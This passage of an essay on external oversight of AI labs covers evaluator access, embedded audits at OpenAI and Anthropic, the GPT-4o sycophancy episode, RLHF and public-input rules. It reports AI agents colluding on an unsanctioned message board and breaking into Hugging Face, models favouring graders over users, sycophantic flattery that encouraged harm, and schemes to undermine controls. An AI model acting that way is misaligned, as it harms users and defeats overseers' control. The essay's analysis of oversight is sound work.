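| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the weights and internal activity | Comprehensive |

METR's work on Sol was probably closest to AL2. More access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a danger, but it also creates more opportunities for theft and takes more of the lab's time. The labels are useful mainly because they stop a lab from describing a week with a chatbot and a month with the weights as the same kind of "external testing".

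These levels describe how well an evaluator can examine a model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, argues for examining the company. It is the founding paper of AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage has run since leaving OpenAI. Auditors would check a lab's safety and security claims against confidential evidence and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks with methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

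The argument for auditing the whole company is that a safe model in a badly run lab can still lead to a disaster. The weights might be easy to steal, or an executive might ignore a warning. A broad audit could find such problems, while an evaluation of one model probably wouldn't. But financial auditors can rely on detailed rules about what a company's accounts should show, and few comparable rules exist for AI. Without them, an audit could confirm that a lab follows its own framework even though the framework is too weak.

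### METR's investigation of the break-in

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was an early attempt to examine more than a finished model. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to independently audit the incident. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had also worked on the company's own investigation.

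METR published its report in August 2026 as a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. To count them, METR almost certainly needed detailed records of what the agents did, which evaluators of finished models don't normally get.

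Even with full cooperation, investigators who arrive after an incident can't study what nobody recorded, and they may not know which records to ask for. Studying the agents' conduct also doesn't establish whether managers ignored earlier warnings. An evaluator embedded in June might have known about any such warnings.

The public has even less evidence. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI in August for the logs of several incidents. OpenAI referred him to the assessments by METR and Redwood Research, among other documents, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company still hadn't released the logs. OpenAI had a reasonable case for not publishing them, since records of a successful cyberattack could help other attackers, but it could have shown them to Congress privately. Anyone who wants to know what the agents did has to trust METR's reading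 of the evidence and OpenAI's decision about what METR should see.

### The dismissed researchers

An outside investigator also needs employees who feel free to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Wang was a programme manager.

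OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. After the three published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also quotes the company as saying it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns.

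The researchers give a very different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The Information had published an article about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, and all three deny leaking concerns about this to the publication.

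Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute over Korbak's dismissal, and both accounts could be partly true. He may have told METR something that company rules didn't allow him to share, and he may have thought that an honest investigation required it. If so, whether OpenAI treated him fairly depends on what the rules said and whether anyone had explained them. A company with trade secrets is entitled to enforce such rules. But OpenAI walked METR's main contact out of the building without publicly explaining what he did wrong, so other employees can't tell what they are allowed to say to an evaluator, and their safest course is to say very little.

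The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it signed one with METR. Its work with METR therefore didn't end, but the fear of reduced access was better founded.

### The embedded programmes of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, as part of a wider proposal for slowing AI development. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would work inside the company. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens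 inside models.

| Host and evaluator | Size of the project | Subject and access | Conditions and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people | Anthropic had pledged employee-level access | In November METR reported on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
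| OpenAI: METR | One training run at first | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; samples of attempts and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI: Transluce | On-site staff for six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; a handful of models and many transcripts | One public report, covering released models only |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs; model internals | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

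METR's report on Anthropic shows that outside evaluation can cause trouble for the lab that hosts it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report raised concern about how close labs were to AI that builds better AI on its own. Some people responded by calling for new regulation.

The four projects at OpenAI differ a good deal in how far they check the company, and Apollo's is the most ambitious. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Starting with training makes sense because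 Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

Goodfire's project is closer to ordinary research help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's staff, so outsiders will learn less from it than from Apollo's.

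### Is it employee-like access?

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and approves of the four choices, but concludes that it doesn't meet the promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

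A new employee finds out what is going wrong by talking to colleagues and reading their messages, but outside assessors have less access. At OpenAI, only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. Models that OpenAI deploys internally can access those messages, even though the people checking its AI systems cannot. OpenAI may have good reasons to restrict assessors' access, since Slack also contains personnel matters and product plans, but it could have opened selected channels to them.

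Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish that. If it couldn't find the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions.

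The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact. But employees with an unwelcome story would know that the company might soon hear about it, and after the October dismissals, some would probably decide not to tell it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That fairly describes the material, which includes unreleased models and saved versions from different stages of training. OpenAI is only partly right about standards, because the AI Evaluator Forum has one, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce plans to use it to document its working conditions.

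The new terms are better than the 2025 contracts in some respects. The 2025 contracts treated the agreement itself as secret, but Apollo and Transluce have both published their main conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its argument. An ordinary employee couldn't publish a critical report at all, so the evaluators have more freedom to publish than Altman's phrase suggests.

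Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, giving the committee a source of information that management hasn't edited. Transluce can also take a dispute to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve it. But the agreement makes Transluce's work less useful by barring it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that such a model behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it would report this to the committee but couldn't tell the public.

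### The December dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and complained of an attempt to influence decisions during the talks, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

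The disagreement depends partly on the meaning of "initial". OpenAI had described two stages, so Chen may have meant that Apollo would start with a small piece of training and see more later. But OpenAI had promised models, training checkpoints, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour in the first stage. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI is offering less than it announced for that stage.

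Access to part of one training run might let Apollo judge whether that part rewarded deception. It couldn't establish whether models had tried anything similar while staff were using them, because that evidence comes from a different stage. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", which seems right unless more access is added. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It agreed to them anyway, presumably because it hoped a modest pilot would lead to something better.

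### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

The dispute illustrates the most serious objection, that a voluntary evaluator can work only as long as the lab allows it. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access, and can let a pilot expire. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions. Under the terms they have described, Apollo and Transluce can report a danger but cannot stop a training run.

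Evaluators respond to restrictions by making them public. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI withheld the monitoring records, readers would at least know that a report finding no problems didn't cover them. The threat of embarrassment gives OpenAI a reason to grant more requests. But this works only if people pay attention to the limitations, and if the evaluator can risk annoying a company whose cooperation it needs. Meinke's public complaint is an encouraging sign that evaluators can take that risk.

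Critics also worry that evaluators lend a lab credibility it hasn't earned. This can happen without anyone saying anything false. In its reply to Casar, OpenAI cited two independent assessments, which a reader could easily take for a general endorsement. Faisal points out that OpenAI also uses outside assessors in its case against publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI may therefore pay for this programme partly to influence regulation. If so, it has an interest in making the checks look thorough, which the December dispute has made harder.

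A lab that admitted evaluators to persuade its rivals to slow down would want the evaluators to have deep access, since rivals have no reason to trust a superficial inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their pledges during a debate about slowing down together, which fits this motive. OpenAI's narrow terms fit it less well, though legal caution and concern about secrets could also explain them.

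There are also very few qualified evaluators. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and now has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about two leading labs at once. Six people working for four months do two years of one person's work, and they have to cover models that produce far more text than anyone could read. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 attempts at a task. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen attempts would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. The right to search the records and start with behaviour that monitors have flagged is therefore more valuable than the right to read a large sample. But starting with flagged behaviour makes an evaluator dependent on how well the lab's monitors work, which is one of the things it is supposed to check.

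Labs worry about leaks. An evaluator who works at two competitors could accidentally reveal one's methods to the other, and saved versions of an unreleased model would be valuable to thieves. OpenAI's protocols require a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides. These sensible precautions answer much of the objection to showing evaluators more. The worry about leaks does less to justify limits on whom evaluators can talk to, because an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement can keep a conversation as secret as a document.

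### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A rival lab has the skills and computers that small evaluators lack, and it doesn't need the other lab's money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on some of the other's models, and both published the results in August. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* reports that the labs wanted to find blind spots in each other's internal tests and show how labs could work together on safety.

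When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both published unflattering results about the other lab's models and some that didn't flatter their own. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but got more answers wrong. A customer might prefer either, depending on how serious a mistake would be. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 did well on most of Anthropic's alignment tests.

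Rival labs aren't neutral evaluators. A lab gains customers if its competitor looks careless, and two labs that will test each other again may both soften their criticism. Repeated exchanges could still build trust, which Askell and colleagues identified as a condition for cooperating on safety. But the labs exchanged only models already on sale, so neither learned what the other was training.

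## Feedback from users, experts and the public

Users usually come across a model's faults while doing something else, whereas rival labs and professional evaluators look for them deliberately. How much feedback matters depends on what it can change. Suppose ChatGPT praises someone's plan to put their savings into a friend's nightclub. If the user clicks the thumbs-up button, OpenAI may train later versions to give more answers like that one, even if nobody there reads the rating. A psychologist who advises OpenAI might warn that the model flatters people, but this helps only if managers act on the warning, for example by delaying an update. Someone who takes part in a public survey might ask for a written rule against flattery, which would work only if the lab adopted it and trained the model to follow it.

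### How ratings train a model

The classic method is slightly older than ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. For example, when someone asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story prompts.

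OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to show GPT-3 what people wanted. They first wrote good answers themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers using a set of about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is

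1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scored answers to 31,000 prompts instead of the contractors doing so. Because a model trained this way can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates, OpenAI subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from what it had learned from the demonstrations.

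Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased, though, and it was more offensive than GPT-3 when told to be, because it was better at following instructions.

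The training also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage recovered most of the loss, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Ouyang and colleagues worried that labs might not adopt an alignment method that made models much worse at other tasks. This method was cheap, since the final training runs used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, not counting experiments or the contractors' pay. It also gave customers a much better product, so a lab would have a commercial reason to pay for it even if it didn't fear a disaster.

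InstructGPT learned the preferences of contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It also picked up some faults from the instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote for the contractors. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

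Labs have since changed most parts of this method. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several successors. Direct Preference Optimization trains the model on pairs of winning and losing answers without building a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, which is roughly what a thumbs-up button supplies. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with an AI judge that chooses between answers according to written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the private choices of contractors. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Human ratings are now one of several influences on a model, so the effect of any one influence is harder to predict.

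### Releasing a model in order to learn from it

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually and improving them as people use them, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons. Real use includes unusual situations that show up only at scale, and a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt.

Because ChatGPT has so many users, their feedback can reveal failures too rare for testers to find. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation, the failure would happen about 500 times in the first week, and somebody would probably report it.

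But then about 500 people would have encountered the failure before OpenAI fixed it, without having volunteered as testers. People in a drug trial know they are in one and can leave. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user similarly asked for a list of what each update changed and a way to postpone or decline updates.

Gradual release is easiest to defend when the likely harm is mild, the lab will notice it quickly, and the lab can withdraw the model. It is a bad way to find out whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, and it doesn't work for published weights, which can't be withdrawn. Gradual release also suits a company that wants revenue, and a lab that would have released the model anyway can describe its customers' complaints as research. Releasing a model to a small group first, as OpenAI did with Astra, is therefore better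 evidence of a safety motive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it wrote some that celebrated hunger.

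The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a new reward in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If training uses only the main reward, the model learns to give the honest answer. If users' ratings count for a third of the total, the two answers tie at 0.83. If the ratings count for more than that, the model learns to flatter. This can happen even if nobody decides that flattery is good and most thumbs-up clicks are reasonable.

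OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the automated tests it used to approve a launch measured it. The results of those tests looked good. A trial with a small number of users also went well, which isn't surprising, since people tend to like a model that agrees with them. Some of the expert testers, whose job was to spend time talking to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style and didn't call it sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

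By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to announce even small changes. These two plans partly meet the forum user's request, though customers still couldn't decline an update.

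Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a technical outage. The comparison is fair because OpenAI explained a bad decision in enough detail for other labs to avoid it, though it had no obligation to do so.

The episode gives some support to gradual release, because OpenAI noticed the fault and began to undo it within four days. But testers had already picked up a hint of it before the release, so OpenAI might not have needed the public to find it. The episode is better evidence for listening to experts even when their concerns haven't yet been measured. It also shows a weakness in the idea that commercial pressure makes models safer, because customers' approval was one of the things that made GPT-4o worse, and OpenAI had to go against their ratings to fix it.

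### Advisers and rewards for finding flaws

OpenAI has since sought more outside expert advice. In October 2025 it set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which includes psychologists and psychiatrists. OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. Such a council can raise a problem that nobody has defined yet, as the GPT-4o testers nearly did, but managers can ignore the council as easily as they can ignore testers.

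Labs also pay people who report flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety test. A reward like this covers only the flaws the lab has thought to ask about, but a jailbreak either works or doesn't, so the result is harder for a manager who doesn't want to delay a launch to dispute.

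### Written rules as something to argue with

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Some of its rules are fixed, such as refusing to help someone build a bomb, and others are defaults that a user can change. For example, ChatGPT shouldn't insult people, but it can if they ask it to roast them. OpenAI also makes promises in the Model Spec about its own conduct, including that it won't train models to increase revenue or keep people on the site when that doesn't benefit them.

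Publishing the rules for a model's behavior helps critics tell whether a behavior is a fault or a policy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so users could say that GPT-4o was breaking OpenAI's own rules. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* makes the related point that people who know what a lab intends also know what to try to change. But the GPT-4o update shows that a model can break a written rule when training rewards the opposite behavior.

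OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes a major revision in February 2025 partly to outside feedback. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and the public can comment but not vote. A group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

### OpenAI asks 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more systematic attempt to involve the public. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, took part. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and gave reasons. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language, and they did not have to read the Model Spec.

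OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably slightly overstates how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, so it may have filled gaps in the rules with what people usually like.

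The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into edits. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and an AI model checked them against the reasons people had given. Only the researcher worked out that participants would want ChatGPT to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response by hand would be impractical with a million participants.

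OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarified that ChatGPT may write political material for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. A user can therefore ask for a speech in favour of a candidate, as long as it doesn't exploit the particular weaknesses of a person or group.

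OpenAI didn't adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write political material tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because this could enable manipulation on a huge scale. Many also wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

The refusal on political targeting seems right. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored letter looks harmless unless you consider the danger of ten million such letters. OpenAI admits that the study didn't ask people to weigh such trade-offs. Participants also never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own.

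*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up meant to record people's reasons more carefully, published about 15,000 criteria for what a good answer to each of 986 prompts should do or avoid. Participants wrote many of them. Scores based on these criteria were right a little over 60% of the time about which of two new answers a person would prefer. They matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they describe average opinion better than any individual's. Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for leaving out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another called for including the Islamic context.

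The shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often favours the dominant views. A lab that trained only on this version would get a more consistent model but overlook the people who disagreed.

### Anthropic trains a model on public rules

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public helped write. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

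To keep a large group from overruling a small one, as it could in a simple majority vote, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed with it. If 95% of a group of 700 agreed with a statement but only 40% of a group of 300 did, nearly 79% of all participants would support it. Its score would still be 0.38, below the cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. This scoring partly answers that objection, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

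About half the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than banned bad behaviour. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
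|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The helpfulness scores are too close to distinguish. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is barely statistically significant and means people would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time. Even the gap's direction is slightly uncertain, because the paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness".

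The difference is clearer in the models' answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the model with the public constitution declined more often when asked for political opinions, which evidence can't settle.

Changing the rules therefore changed the model without making it less capable. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model obeyed any particular rule, because Huang and colleagues could not measure that directly. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated whether models obey particular rules. OpenAI has since begun to address this for its own rules by publishing a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible.

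Anthropic used a principle about disability rights from this research when it trained Claude 3, but it didn't adopt the whole public constitution. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that explains the reasons for its principles, which gives critics more to engage with than a list of rules. Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that September. The 37-page draft focuses on keeping people in control of very capable AI and is supposed to guide Microsoft's models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It isn't clear that outside comment has changed either document, though Microsoft still has time to revise its draft before using it.

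### When consultation amounts to influence

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that OpenAI makes the final decision, not the people it surveys. This is unavoidable to some extent, because a company that is legally responsible for a product can't let 1,000 members of the public write its rules. But feedback has influence only if it changes what the company does.

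OpenAI's survey doesn't do very well on this test. The company distinguishes between clarifying a rule and changing a principle, and the political edit was a clarification because OpenAI already meant to allow that kind of content. OpenAI didn't adopt the two proposals that would have made a larger difference to users, even if it had good reasons. Anthropic's disability principle is a better example of influence because it came from the public and ended up in a product, but it was one principle out of dozens.

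Complaints about GPT-4o probably had more effect in four days than Anthropic's survey had in months. Users can embarrass a company or take their subscriptions elsewhere, but someone who only receives a manipulative message that ChatGPT wrote has less power over the company. A survey is one of the few ways to hear from such people, but Anthropic excluded anyone who had no familiarity with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

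OpenAI is fairly open about what it hopes to gain. It says its public-input work is meant to make how it shapes its models more legitimate, and the Model Spec lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as one of its three goals. A company can want that and still take the public's answers seriously. OpenAI could show that it takes them seriously by letting participants check the final wording and by deciding in advance how much support would oblige it to adopt a proposal or explain in public why it won't. Both steps would cost very little compared with a training run. OpenAI has already released the survey data, so outsiders can at least look for popular requests that never became proposals.

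## Governments as lawmakers and customers

OpenAI has to obey the law, whereas it was free to reject survey participants' requests for tailored political messages. It can try to influence legislation, though, and it sells its models to some of the governments that write and enforce the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI was backing four AI bills headed to California's governor while the state's attorney general was investigating the company. The same safety report can satisfy a regulator and reassure a government buyer, so it is often hard to tell which of them a lab had in mind when it paid for the work.

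### How OpenAI's position changed

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. A year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author in August 2024 that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it would not have covered dangerous uses of smaller models.

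In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House exempting labs from state laws on frontier model security if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. That August it asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a lab as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI had already signed both, so this arrangement would have required little more of it.

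Congress let state AI rules stand. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, an AI disclosure law, that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

In September 2026 Lehane listed both of these, along with Illinois's SB 315, among the measures OpenAI "has supported". That overstates its support for SB 53, since a month before the bill passed OpenAI was asking California to accept other commitments instead. Lehane also called for mandatory national requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants the states to converge on similar safeguards that Congress can later adopt, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".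 In 2025 it had wanted federal policy to displace the state rules.

OpenAI admits it hadn't endorsed some of these bills before, and says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is plausible, because Astra had just become the first model OpenAI rated Critical. But OpenAI also had less reason to oppose the bills by then. Two large states already had laws, so a similar national standard would add little work and might stop other states from writing stricter ones. The Hugging Face break-in had also made opposition to safety rules harder to defend in public.

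The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed that day would have placed little burden on it. AB 1864 regulates companies that make DNA to order, AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a way to recognise organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Only SB 1119, which requires age checks and audits for companion chatbots that children use, puts duties directly on companies like OpenAI. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could only influence whether Newsom signed them.

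Another of Lehane's proposals is better evidence that OpenAI will accept rules that hurt it. If a lab's model broke through another organisation's security during development or testing and got into its protected systems, as OpenAI's models did in July, the lab would have to tell that organisation promptly in writing.

Anthropic had gone further in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes requiring a qualified third party to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If they revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Lehane wants governments to set "shared safety bars" for slowing or stopping development, but doesn't clearly propose giving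 an official the power to stop a launch.

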